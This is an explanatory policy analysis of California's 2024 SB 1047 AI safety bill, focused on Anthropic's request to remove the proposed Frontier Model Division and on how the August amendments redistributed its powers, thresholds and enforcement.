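# Anthropic's push to remove SB 1047's Frontier Model Division, and the reasons it gave

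## What was the Frontier Model Division, and what could it have done?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from the most expensive AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on 7 February, with three advocacy groups as sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Both houses passed it by the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Until August, the bill included a new state office, the Frontier Model Division (FMD), to oversee the companies that train such models. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked legislators to remove the office from the bill.

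Anthropic criticised the 3 July 2024 text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which applied to "covered models". A model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A model was also covered if it was made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 18 June, the most advanced models at the time had used about a tenth of the 10^26 threshold.

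The bill was concerned with "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; the same scale of loss from a model's actions, taken with little human oversight, that would be crimes if a human did them; and other harms of comparable gravity. Harm from information that people could find elsewhere did not count.

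Before training a covered model, its developer had to write and follow a safety and security protocol (SSP), a plan for testing the model and managing its catastrophic risks. The SSP had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined "reasonable assurance" only as something short of full or practical certainty. The SSP also had to specify the tests and the results that would suffice, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and state when the developer would shut the model down. The bill also barred developers from releasing any covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

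The Attorney General, the state's chief law officer, could enforce the bill by suing over a breach of any provision. The Labor Commissioner could also sue over some of the whistleblower rules, but the FMD could not sue anyone.

### From the Department of Technology to a five-member board

Wiener's original bill placed the FMD in the Department of Technology, according to *California's SB-1047* (2024), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. The department usually approves and oversees the state's own IT projects. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis of 2 April, described the FMD as the "central governmental entity" overseeing frontier AI development in California.

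The 8 April text of the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) would have made the FMD's guidance binding on developers. A developer that could not rule out dangerous capabilities in advance would have had to "implement all covered guidance", which included guidance from the FMD and from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, along with industry best practices. Its SSP would also have had to meet any other criteria the FMD stated in guidance. The FMD could therefore have added to what the law required of every SSP by publishing new guidance.

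Industry groups called this unworkable because, they said, nobody could yet tell what would qualify as a best practice or whose standards counted. Senate Judiciary Committee staff partly agreed, calling the language "arguably overly vague", but also suggested that Wiener strengthen the FMD's role. At a hearing on 23 April, Wiener reported amendments that clarified the definition of covered guidance and authorised the FMD to issue guidance to help developers, according to a transcript from the California news organisation CalMatters (2024). The duty to implement the guidance remained in the bill until June.

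The June amendments reduced the duty to implement guidance to a duty to "consider" it. But they also let the FMD accredit the third-party auditors that developers would have to hire from 2028, and change the compute thresholds that decided which models the law covered. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read this as letting the FMD decide who fell under the bill and "how strictly to enforce compliance".

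The amendments moved the FMD into the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), an existing state agency, and put it under a new Board of Frontier Models, independent of the Department of Technology. From January 2026 the board would have had five members. The Governor would have appointed one each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, subject to Senate confirmation. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would have appointed one each. Staff hoped that this mix would keep the FMD's work "fair and free of bias".

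About two weeks later, the 3 July text dropped auditor accreditation and left the FMD only the job of issuing guidance on good auditing. By the time Anthropic wrote, the FMD had therefore already lost one of the two powers that had prompted the board.

### The duties in the July text

Section 11547.6 of the July text listed the FMD's duties. Leaving aside the yearly publication of inflation-adjusted dollar figures, they come to this:

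| Subject | What the FMD would have done | Force on developers |
|---|---|---|
| Certifications | Review developers' compliance certifications each year and publish summarised findings | None from the review itself |
| Safety incidents | Publish anonymised incident reports | None from publication |
| Violations | Advise the Attorney General | None unless the Attorney General acted |
| Guidance, standards and best practices | Issue them on preventing unreasonable risks and on audits; review its guidance every 24 months | Developers had to "consider" applicable guidance |
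| Emergencies | Describe AI events likely to amount to a state of emergency; appoint a committee to advise the Governor | None; the Governor's authority stayed as it was |
| Open-source AI | Appoint a committee on model evaluation, tax credits and future policy | None |
| Jury instructions | Draft them for the Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts | None unless the Council adopted them |
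| Fees | Charge enough to cover the reasonable cost of its work | Binding |
| Compute thresholds | Reset them by regulation by 1 January 2027, then every year | Binding |

The bill also required developers to send the FMD their SSPs, and any revised version within 10 business days. They had to report any safety incident to the FMD within 72 hours, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) or a model acting on its own without a user's request. Operators of large computing clusters had to keep records on customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and give those records to the FMD or the Attorney General on request.

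The July text did not authorize the FMD to approve or refuse a model, reject an SSP, inspect a laboratory or impose a fine, so Assembly staff had a fair basis for claiming that the bill created no licensing regime. In the spring, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had asked for the FMD to have authority to audit developers itself, or else for mandatory audits by firms the FMD certified. The July text required independent audits from 2028, but did not require the FMD to certify the auditors.

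The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), writing for business clients in July, nonetheless listed "rulemaking" on unreasonable risks and open-source AI among the FMD's powers. That overstates the FMD's authority, because Section 11547.6 ordered it to issue regulations only in the paragraph on thresholds. The bill's wording made the mistake easy, though, since the FMD's guidance could include "more specific components of or requirements under" developers' legal duties. Developers only had to consider this guidance, but a cautious lawyer might well have read a "requirement" as a rule.

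### Thresholds and fees

The FMD's power to change the thresholds was limited. It had to consider how much compute dangerous models had actually used, similar federal thresholds, and comments from academia, industry, government and the open-source community. Only the Legislature could change the $100 million cost floor, apart from an annual inflation adjustment. If the FMD issued no regulation by the deadline, the original figures stayed in force.

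Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wanted the FMD to have this power because a fixed compute threshold could prove too high or too low. A model trained with 10^25 operations, the European Union's threshold, might one day be dangerous, or models at 10^26 might turn out to be harmless and burden the FMD with unnecessary filings. The first problem would have been hard to fix, though, because a lower compute threshold would have covered a smaller model only if its training still cost more than $100 million. Staff conceded that falling prices might require the Legislature to act.

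The July text set no cost floor for fine-tuning, however. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model past the compute threshold became its developer and took on all of a developer's duties. Staff thought the starting threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations was probably too high, since it left the original developer responsible for other people's modifications that used up to nearly a third of the original compute. They cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures that put GPT-4's training at 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text). OpenAI, by comparison, had said that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or about 200,000 tokens, which is about 65 million times less data. If the FMD had lowered the threshold because of such evidence, responsibility would have passed to companies spending far less than $100 million of their own. Setting this threshold was probably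 the FMD's most consequential binding power, and it got less attention than the 10^26 threshold for covered models.

The FMD could have charged fees for filing a certification, among other things, but only up to the reasonable cost of its work under the relevant section of the bill. The fees would have gone into a dedicated fund, which the FMD could not have spent until the Legislature appropriated the money.

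### How guidance could gain force

The duty to "consider" the FMD's guidance was weak but legally binding. It was in Section 22603, which set out developers' safety duties, and breaking any requirement of that section was unlawful. A developer would therefore have broken the law by never looking at the guidance, but not merely by choosing another course after considering it.

Suppose the FMD had recommended a particular test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and a developer preferred its own. The developer's SSP would still have had to provide reasonable assurance, and its safeguards would still have had to be reasonable. The bill barely defined those terms, so a published state standard would have been the obvious way to judge whether the developer had met them.

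Each year the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would then have had to certify under penalty of perjury that the company complied with Section 22603. The certification had to include an assessment of the risk that the SSP might prove insufficient, and a description of how the officer had checked compliance. Another sworn certification would have been due within 30 days of a model's first release. An officer who had set aside the state's recommended test would have been swearing, under the same penalty, that the company's alternative met the law.

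The FMD would have reviewed that certification and could have advised the Attorney General that the company fell short. If the case reached a jury, the judge might have used instructions the FMD had drafted. The July text required those proposed instructions to cover the rigour and quality of the developer's SSP, how to judge whether it was better or worse than those of similar developers, and the role of the FMD's own regulations.

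Others would have made the final decisions. The Attorney General could have ignored the Division's advice, the Judicial Council could have rejected its proposed jury instructions, and a court would have decided what was reasonable. But this one office would have written the standard, reviewed compliance with it, advised the prosecutor and proposed how jurors should weigh the evidence. Most companies would probably have found it cheaper to follow the guidance than to defend a departure from it, though this is a guess, since the bill never took effect.

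For violations from 1 January 2026, the Attorney General could have sought civil penalties even if no one had been hurt. The maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for any later one. For a model that cost $100 million in compute to train, those limits were $10 million and $30 million. A late incident report or a deficient SSP could in principle have led to such a claim, though a court could have awarded far less than the maximum.

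A judge could order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model only if the model had already caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. That threshold was well below critical harm, but until it was met, the bill's main sanction was financial penalties.

### The case for the office, and its price

Most of the letters in support were about the bill as a whole, with little on the FMD. The case for an office therefore comes largely from the committee analyses, and it starts from the concern that companies can't be trusted to police themselves. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its June analysis with a letter from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, who wrote that the companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The Future of Life Institute similarly said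 in the spring that large technology companies "should not be grading their own homework".

Timing was the other consideration. The June analysis quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that regulation would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harms. On that view, someone in government had to read the safety plans before any harm occurred and keep the thresholds up to date. Senate staff thought the subject was technical enough that the FMD would need more resources. Assembly staff added that the burden was modest, because the required risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. Opponents disputed this. The California Chamber of Commerce complained of vague requirements and harsh penalties, and an industry coalition wanted the state to wait for the federal AI Safety Institute to finish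 its own standards.

The official cost estimate was small by state standards. GovOps expected to spend between $5 million and $10 million a year on the FMD and its board, according to a legislative analysis reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). The state's Department of Justice would also have spent between the high hundreds of thousands and the low millions of dollars a year on enforcement. Wiener expected the bill to reach only a "very small handful" of developers. If five developers had covered the whole GovOps budget through fees, each would have paid $1 million to $2 million a year, compared with at least $100 million for a training run.

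Staffing the division looked harder than funding it. The Department of Technology, which the bill asked to set up a public computing cluster, reported that private employers often paid AI specialists two or three times what the state could, plus bonuses and stock options. According to the legislative analysis, GovOps was likely to have the same problem hiring.

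## Why did Anthropic want the Division removed?

Anthropic (2024) gave its reasons in a seven-page letter headed "Support If Amended". Hank Dempsey, the company's state and local policy lead, signed it on 23 July 2024 and addressed it to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Senator Wiener received a copy, which is probably why people often call it a letter to him.

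Anthropic promised to support the bill if legislators adopted all of its amendments. If they adopted only some, it "may or may not" support the result, and it would not support the July text. Abolishing the Division was one of six main changes it wanted, along with nine smaller ones, so that change alone would not have guaranteed the company's support.

### From an immature science to an unnecessary office

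Anthropic accepted a good deal of the bill. It wrote that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, and that models would very likely be capable of catastrophic harm in the near future. It also agreed that developers of the most expensive models should have SSPs, tell the public honestly how those plans worked, and have some incentive to make them effective. But it opposed letting the state decide what an SSP had to contain and sue noncompliant companies before anything had gone wrong.

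Anthropic argued that detailed state rules might suit a mature industry, but that best practices in AI safety were still a matter of original research. State agencies could "simply be wrong" about which precautions prevent a catastrophe. Companies would then put their effort into measures that did little, and rules written too early could hold the whole industry to poor practices for years.

As evidence, Anthropic cited its own Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary plan much like an SSP. Under it, Anthropic tests each generation of its models for dangerous capabilities and adopts stricter safeguards once a model crosses a risk threshold. Its leaders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, had spent months drafting the policy, but the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities. After two major launches, Anthropic judged that the RSP was effective and a reasonable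 burden for any company that could afford to train a covered model.

This is one company's account of its own policy, and Anthropic gave no example of an ambiguity it had found. Still, if the people who wrote the first such policy could not foresee how it would work in practice, a new state office would probably have struggled too. The July text did require the FMD to review its guidance, but only every 24 months, and the RSP had needed rethinking within its first year. The evidence less strongly supports the idea that the state should set no standards at all, since an office can also write loose ones.

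The bill gave the FMD the job of writing the standards that the state would enforce. Anthropic reasoned that if the state stopped enforcing the content of SSPs, the FMD was "no longer needed".

This was a little too quick, because the FMD had other work. For example, Anthropic wanted to keep incident reports, though with a deadline of 15 days instead of 72 hours, but it named no agency to receive them. It also didn't discuss the obvious compromise of letting the FMD publish advice and removing only the penalties behind it. In a second letter, on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described its concern as the FMD's "prescriptive guidance, reinforced by pre-harm enforcement". Legislators could have separated the guidance from the enforcement without closing the office.

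### Distrust of the office itself

Anthropic also had doubts about the FMD that did not depend on the state of the science. It wrote that the agencies enforcing the bill would have a "broad yet vague" mandate in a fast-moving technical field, and that they had no first-hand experience of developing frontier models. It also said the FMD would have such wide latitude that its "opinions or political agenda" might lead it to harm startups, independent developers or innovation in general, as well as the large developers it was meant to oversee.

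Anthropic stated the first two doubts as its own but attributed the last to "many stakeholders", who it said "reasonably worry" about the FMD. It therefore called the worry reasonable without predicting that the FMD would behave this way. The wording also suited the letter, which blamed much of the opposition to the bill on provisions that had little to do with safety and presented removing them as a way to win broader support.

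### The deterrence approach

Anthropic proposed to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes rather than have an office write standards for them to follow. Any company developing a model that cost more than $100 million to train would have to write and publish an SSP, but would decide for itself what was in it. If a catastrophe followed, the quality of the SSP would help determine whether the company had exercised reasonable care. If the SSP fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to the catastrophe, the company would share liability even if someone else had misused the model.

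Anthropic defended this last step by contrasting AI with laptops. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts don't blame the manufacturer, which had no realistic way to prevent it. But an AI system can in principle be trained to refuse to help, so Anthropic thought developers had a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. In its view, the bill would mostly strengthen and clarify existing tort law, the law under which people sue for harm done to them.

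Under Anthropic's proposal, the state could still have acted before a catastrophe in a few cases. It could have sued a developer that failed to write, publish or follow an SSP, or that made materially false statements about one, and it could have stepped in against an imminent catastrophic risk. *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, published by the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill, described the request as removing civil penalties unless a violation caused harm or an imminent risk. That made the proposal sound weaker than it was, because the state could have sued a company for ignoring its own SSP even if nobody had been hurt.

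Suppose a developer published an SSP and followed it exactly, but the plan's test for whether the model could help build a biological weapon was weak. Under the July text, the Attorney General could have sued on the ground that the plan did not give reasonable assurance. Under Anthropic's proposal, the state would have had to wait until the danger was imminent or the catastrophe had happened.

Anthropic counted this freedom as an advantage. "Honest skeptics" of catastrophic risk could decline to guard against dangers they didn't believe in, "at their own peril". But the developers least worried about a catastrophe would have taken the fewest precautions, and most of its victims would have had no say in that choice.

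The proposal also left open who would define best practice. Anthropic expected it to emerge as companies experimented and published their SSPs. Until then, a court judging a failed SSP would have had little to compare it with except other companies' plans, so published state guidance might have helped.

GovOps would have taken over a reduced form of one of the FMD's powers. As people learned more about which large models were safe, it could have raised the threshold for covered models after public notice and comment, but it could not have lowered the threshold. A mistake by GovOps could therefore have exempted a dangerous model, but could not have brought smaller developers under the law.

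This fits awkwardly with Anthropic's complaint about inexperience. Dean W. Ball, a critic of the bill at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, described GovOps as a provider of back-office services such as HR and IT. In *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, a debate recorded in August for the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said GovOps lacked the institutional culture to regulate AI. Anthropic could reply that an agency with one narrow power needs less expertise than one that writes safety standards. But deciding which large models are harmless enough to exempt still takes technical judgment.

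### How far the July text justified the worries

The complaint about vagueness was fair. The California Legislature had told the FMD to issue whatever guidance, standards and best practices were "necessary to prevent unreasonable risks", without defining "unreasonable" or the limits of what might be necessary. But this guidance had to concern critical harm, a narrower subject than Anthropic implied, so the text would have given the FMD little support for protecting jobs or settling copyright disputes. A political agenda would mainly have affected how strict the guidance on catastrophic risk was.

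Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, stressed in The Cognitive Revolution debate that the FMD's guidance to developers would not have been mandatory. Ball answered that non-binding guidance often matters a great deal and can lead to arbitrary government. He cited Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, who had praised open-source AI and, according to Ball, hinted that companies could face trouble if they later closed their models. A company that came to think its next open release was dangerous might then fear one agency if it released the model and another if it did not.

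Ball was speaking about GovOps after the August amendments, and said he was much less concerned than in the bill's early months. He described two ways GovOps's guidance could go wrong. Powerful interest groups, such as hospitals, lawyers, teachers and government employees, might use the regime to keep AI out of their fields. Or officials who knew far less than the companies might produce generic checklists, everyone would grow complacent, and a danger nobody had thought of would slip through. The second problem is close to Anthropic's argument about ineffective rules, and seems more likely than the first for an office confined to critical harm.

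Opponents in California's business community complained that a shifting threshold would bring startups under the bill. That worry was weak for companies training models from scratch, because the Division could not lower the $100 million cost minimum.

They had a better case on fine-tuning, where the July text had no dollar floor. The bill's main thresholds implied a price of $100 million for 10^26 operations. At that price, reaching the starting threshold for fine-tuning would have cost about $30 million. That cost would have fallen with the price of computing even if the FMD had done nothing. In his *Guide to SB 1047* (2024), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, expected it to drop below $10 million by January 2027.

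So the FMD could also have used its discretion to help smaller companies, by raising the threshold as computing got cheaper. Startups needed a floor in the statute, which abolishing the office would not have created.

Anthropic asked for such a floor, but as one of its minor changes, and it did not connect the request to the FMD. Responsibility would have passed to the fine-tuner only if fine-tuning cost at least $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the threshold would have been $100 million. Anthropic noted that fine-tuning on this scale was rare, so few independent developers would have come near the threshold.

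### Would liability come too late?

Critics who feared a catastrophe mostly objected to the replacement. On LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, one commenter discussing Anthropic's letter gave the example of a developer worth $5 billion. If the developer causes $1 billion of damage, it can pay for it, so the threat of liability gives it a reason to be careful. But it can lose no more than $5 billion, so any damage beyond that amount costs it nothing extra. If its model contributes to a $400 billion catastrophe, the most it can lose is just over 1% of the damage.

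The commenter concluded that the law should penalise the risk itself, as it penalises nuclear plants for unsafe practices that have caused no accident. Liability might still work if developers first learned to be careful from several smaller disasters, but it would fail if the first disaster were also the largest.

Another participant suggested compulsory insurance. An insurer would charge careless developers more, so carelessness would cost them money before any harm occurred. But the insurer would have to recognise which precautions worked, a difficulty Anthropic had already raised about the state, and would have to stay solvent after paying a claim. Anthropic did not ask for compulsory insurance in July, but in August it named insurance regulation as one possible way to give companies incentives.

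The July letter's proposal partly met the objection that enforcement would come too late, because it still allowed enforcement against imminent catastrophic risks. For that to work, someone in government would have had to recognise the danger in time. Published safety and security protocols and whistleblowers would have helped, but without the Frontier Model Division, no office would have had the job of reading the protocols.

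Mowshowitz thought it "rather scary" to reserve serious fines for cases of large or imminent harm, as legislators did in August. He backed the amended bill anyway, partly because a court could still order a negligent developer to change its practices. He also noted that victims could already sue careless companies under existing law. The deterrence approach would therefore have added less new liability than it first appears, and would mainly have contributed a written plan that could be used against the company in court.

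Relying on liability could also make the bill's effects harder to predict, although Anthropic had said that removing the FMD would make them "more objective and predictable". Ball argued in The Cognitive Revolution debate that investigators of a cyberattack seldom know exactly which tools the attacker used, let alone what the attacker typed into an AI model. An ambitious prosecutor could bring a case on incomplete facts, and a single judge's poor opinion could become the national standard. Ball opposed the bill and was not defending the FMD, but his point still weakens Anthropic's claim, because companies can read a regulator's guidance before they act but can read a judgment only after somebody has been sued.

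### Inexperience and self-interest

Some supporters of the bill saw the government's ignorance as a reason to create the FMD. Mowshowitz wrote that the division's purpose was to have people in government who understood frontier models, and that government "badly needs to develop core competency" in the area. A participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that if human-level AI might arrive in two or three years, and an agency takes as long to build, the state had to start at once.

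In August 2024, Anthropic suggested that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years. The Division's first binding regulations were due in January 2027, about two and a half years after Anthropic's July letter. If the Division had spent the time before then hiring staff and reading developers' safety and security protocols, it might have been ready roughly when Anthropic thought such rules could become appropriate. But the July version of the bill also let the Division issue guidance at once, and penalties would have applied from January 2026.

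Calvin, who defended the bill in The Cognitive Revolution debate, agreed "100%" that the companies had far more expertise than GovOps would, and said this was largely why the bill let them design their own tests. But he objected to leaving the tests voluntary, saying that people who had left AI companies had given evidence that commercial pressure could make firms take their safety promises less seriously.

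Anthropic was under the same pressure, and the FMD would have overseen the company. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which had wanted a stronger FMD, accused Anthropic of trying to gut the proposed regulator. He compared its position to banning the US Food and Drug Administration from requiring clinical trials. The comparison overstates the FMD's power, since the FMD could not have kept a model off the market. It also leaves out Anthropic's main argument, that nobody yet knew how to test AI models as reliably as scientists test drugs. But it correctly reflects that Anthropic wanted to change when enforcement would happen.

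Several of Anthropic's other requests would have made life easier for developers, such as removing references to perjury and letting a company ordered to delete a model keep a few heavily secured copies. Other requests would have placed more demands on developers, including Anthropic. Companies would have had to publish their SSPs, which the July text only required them to file with the FMD, and a bad SSP would have counted against them in court. A purely selfish Anthropic might also have seen some advantage in a demanding regulator, since it already had an RSP and some competitors had no such policy. The company's interest is a good reason to want more evidence than its own account of the RSP, but it does not refute the argument about immature science.

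### What other opponents wanted

Other critics of the FMD worried more about how regulators behave than about the science. Mowshowitz reported a warning from Ball and the economist Tyler Cowen that regulators, once created, look for things to regulate and gradually take on more. He conceded that this "has been known to happen". Better science would not have resolved that concern, whereas Anthropic's main objection would have weakened as best practices became established.

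Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution and favoured the final bill, said he had been inclined to withdraw his tentative support when revisions seemed to give the Board of Frontier Models too much power. He thought a misguided board could easily have done more harm than good.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz went much further than Anthropic. According to Calvin, it argued that developers should face no model-level liability, because laws against terrorism and cyberattacks already covered people who misused models. It would therefore have had as much reason to oppose Anthropic's replacement for the FMD as the FMD itself.

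## What did the August 2024 amendments remove, and what did they move elsewhere?

The Assembly Appropriations Committee took up the bill on 15 August 2024, 23 days after Anthropic sent its chair a letter. The committee passed the bill by 11 votes to 3, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy (2024), with amendments that removed the Frontier Model Division. The amendments' full text appeared only on 19 August, so the first press reports came out before anyone could check the details.

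LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists another amended version on 22 August, but the official digests collected by CalMatters show that the Frontier Model Division had already been removed by the 19th. The later digest is almost identical to the earlier one. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the changes by 30 to 9 the next day. The version that both houses passed is called the enrolled text.

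### The two texts compared

The California Legislature's July text gave nearly all the state's new work to the FMD. The California Legislature's enrolled text divided what was left between GovOps and the Attorney General:

| Power or duty | 3 July text | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | FMD resets them every year | GovOps resets them every year |
| Safety guidance | FMD issues it and reviews it every 24 months | GovOps issues it every year |
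| Audits | FMD issues guidance on good practice | GovOps issues binding rules |
| Compliance filings | Go to the FMD under penalty of perjury; FMD reviews them and publishes findings | Go to the Attorney General, with no perjury clause and no duty to review |
| Safety and security protocols | Full copy to the FMD | Redacted copy to the public and the Attorney General, who can ask for the full one |
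| Safety incidents | Reported to the FMD, which publishes anonymised versions | Reported to the Attorney General, with no duty to publish |
| Computing-cluster records | Available to the FMD or Attorney General | Available to the Attorney General |
| Advice on violations | FMD advises the Attorney General | Gone |
| Jury instructions | FMD drafts them | Replaced by factors written into the statute |
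| Emergency guidance and advisory committee | FMD's job | Gone |
| Open-source advisory committee | FMD appoints it | Gone |
| Fees and dedicated fund | FMD charges developers | Gone |
| Board of Frontier Models | Five members, supervising the FMD | Nine members, approving GovOps's regulations and guidance |

In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin described the thresholds, the safety guidance and the audit rules, all of which the state kept, as the FMD's "three most important responsibilities". Calvin worked for one of the bill's sponsors and had reason to present the loss of the FMD as small.

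That count leaves out the FMD's job of reading developers' submissions and telling the Attorney General which developers did not seem to be complying. The enrolled text directed the submissions to the Attorney General but did not require anyone there to read them.

Independent auditors and the public would have filled part of the gap. The public would have gained the right to see SSPs, which it did not have under the July text. But developers would have hired their own auditors, and could have redacted an SSP to protect trade secrets, other confidential information or public safety. Calvin expected the audits to keep companies from redacting too much.

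The amendments changed little about the guidance. The enrolled text kept the wording that had made the FMD's advice look so much like rulemaking, and developers still had to consider the guidance. GovOps had to keep it consistent with guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and NIST, and the board had to approve it before it took effect.

The jury-instruction factors arguably became stronger. The FMD could only have proposed them to the Judicial Council, whereas the enrolled text itself listed the factors for courts to consider in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its SSP, how faithfully it had followed the SSP, how the SSP compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. None of these was conclusive. The July text had also required the FMD to explain how jurors should treat its own regulations,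 but the new list did not mention GovOps. A lawyer could still have offered GovOps's guidance as evidence of what a careful developer would do.

The board gained seats for experts in AI safety, in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also gained a second academic and a second member chosen by the Senate Rules Committee. New conflict-of-interest rules barred members from holding a financial interest in any company the board regulated. One seat was still reserved for the AI industry, so the Governor would have had to find someone from the industry with no financial interest in the companies the bill covered.

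### Where GovOps got more than Anthropic wanted

In its July letter, Anthropic (2024) had asked that GovOps have only the power to raise the threshold for covered models. The enrolled text let GovOps move the thresholds in either direction. It also slightly changed the aim of the definition, from models posing the "greatest risk" of critical harm under the FMD to those posing "significant risk" under GovOps, a category that could include more models.

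The $100 million minimum stayed in the statute, so the power to lower the threshold mattered little for models trained from scratch, as under the July text.

GovOps would have had more room to extend the bill's coverage of fine-tuning. The amendments added a $10 million minimum that no agency could change, but the starting compute threshold still implied a cost of about $30 million. GovOps could have lowered that threshold to cover companies spending between $10 million and $30 million, although falling compute prices would have narrowed that range.

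Anthropic got the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning spending that it had asked for, but not the higher minimum of 10% of the original model's cost for models that had cost more than $100 million. A company that spent $40 million fine-tuning a $1 billion model and passed the compute threshold would therefore have become its developer under the enrolled text, but not under Anthropic's version.

The audit rules were a larger departure from Anthropic's letter, which had not mentioned audits. The enrolled text moved the start of audits from 2028 to 2026 and required GovOps to write binding rules on the integrity, independence, efficiency and effectiveness of the audit process. This restored some of the control over auditors that the Legislature had taken from the FMD in early July. But GovOps had until 1 January 2027 to issue the rules, so auditors might have had only "best practices for auditors"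 to follow in the first year.

### Fines and court orders

The amendments also changed what the state could punish by holding developers to "reasonable care" instead of the July text's "reasonable assurance". Calvin explained that models can behave unexpectedly, that nobody can foresee every harm, and that reasonable care is the most common standard in existing liability law.

The two standards can give different results when the science is poor. If no existing test can measure a certain danger, a developer might take every sensible precaution and still be unable to assure anyone that its model is safe. Under a standard of care, those precautions could be enough. The change partly addressed Anthropic's argument about immature science. Anthropic had also wanted each company to decide the content of its own SSP, but the SSP still had to set out protections that would satisfy the duty of care,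 and a testing procedure that took reasonable care to find unreasonable risks.

Civil penalties kept their old maximums, but the Attorney General could now recover them from a developer only if a violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The harm could fall far short of a catastrophe, but the violation itself had to have caused it, so the state would have had to show that the missing precaution made a difference.

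This protection did not cover operators of computing clusters or auditors. Operators could still be fined for poor record-keeping, and auditors for deliberately or recklessly breaking the rules, even if nobody had been hurt. Their fines were smaller, capped at $10 million for related violations.

By contrast, the amendments broadened the availability of injunctive relief, a court order to do or stop doing something. The July text allowed such an order only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The enrolled text listed "injunctive or declaratory relief" with no condition. Declaratory relief is a ruling that a company has broken the law, without an order to do anything about it.

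Calvin called the change a simplification. He wrote that California courts already grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the standard would have stayed high. The bill also stopped naming shutdown and deletion as remedies. But a threat of irreparable injury can exist well before a danger is imminent, so under the amended text the Attorney General could ask for a court order earlier than before.

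In the enrolled text, the Attorney General could sue over any violation at any time. Only fines required harm or an imminent threat, and modest property damage would have been enough. Some press reports missed this. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* reported that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, although it added that the state could ask a company to stop a dangerous operation.

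### One missing test under three sets of rules

Suppose that in 2027, state guidance recommends testing whether a model becomes dangerous after someone fine-tunes away its safeguards. A developer that has spent $100 million on computing power reads the guidance, decides the test is uninformative, and skips it. It releases the model, and nobody gets hurt.

Under the July text, the developer would have met its duty to consider the guidance. But its SSP had to name specific tests before training began, so the FMD could have noticed the omission early and advised the Attorney General that the SSP did not give reasonable assurance. The Attorney General could then have sued for up to $10 million, but a judge could not have ordered the developer to run the test, because the model had caused no harm and posed no imminent threat.

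Under Anthropic's proposal, the state would have issued no guidance on testing, so the recommendation would have had to come from elsewhere, such as NIST, and the developer could have ignored it. If the developer's SSP had promised the test, the state could have sued it for breaking that promise, though Anthropic did not specify whether this meant a fine. If the SSP had never mentioned the test, the state could have acted only against an imminent catastrophic risk or after a catastrophe. The omission would then have counted against the developer if the test had become best practice.

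Under the enrolled text, the Government Operations Agency would have written the guidance, and the developer would again have had to consider it. The developer's safety and security protocol had to describe a testing procedure before training, but the developer did not have to record its specific tests until release. If the developer left out a test, an auditor might have criticised the omission in a report that the developer had to publish in redacted form. The Attorney General could have asked a court to declare that the developer had not taken reasonable care, or to order the test, but the state could not have collected a civil penalty for the omission.

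In July, the state could have obtained a fine but no order in a case like this one. By the end of August, the amendments had roughly reversed this, and the state could have obtained only an order. That might have been hard to get, because the state would have had to show a threat of irreparable injury, and the missing test was the obvious way to find out whether such a threat existed.

The enrolled text may have been softer than Anthropic's proposal in one respect. If a developer had promised a test in its SSP and then skipped it, the enrolled text would have ruled out a civil penalty until harm or an imminent threat appeared. Anthropic had wanted failure to follow an SSP to remain a ground for enforcement before any harm, and may well have meant that to include fines.

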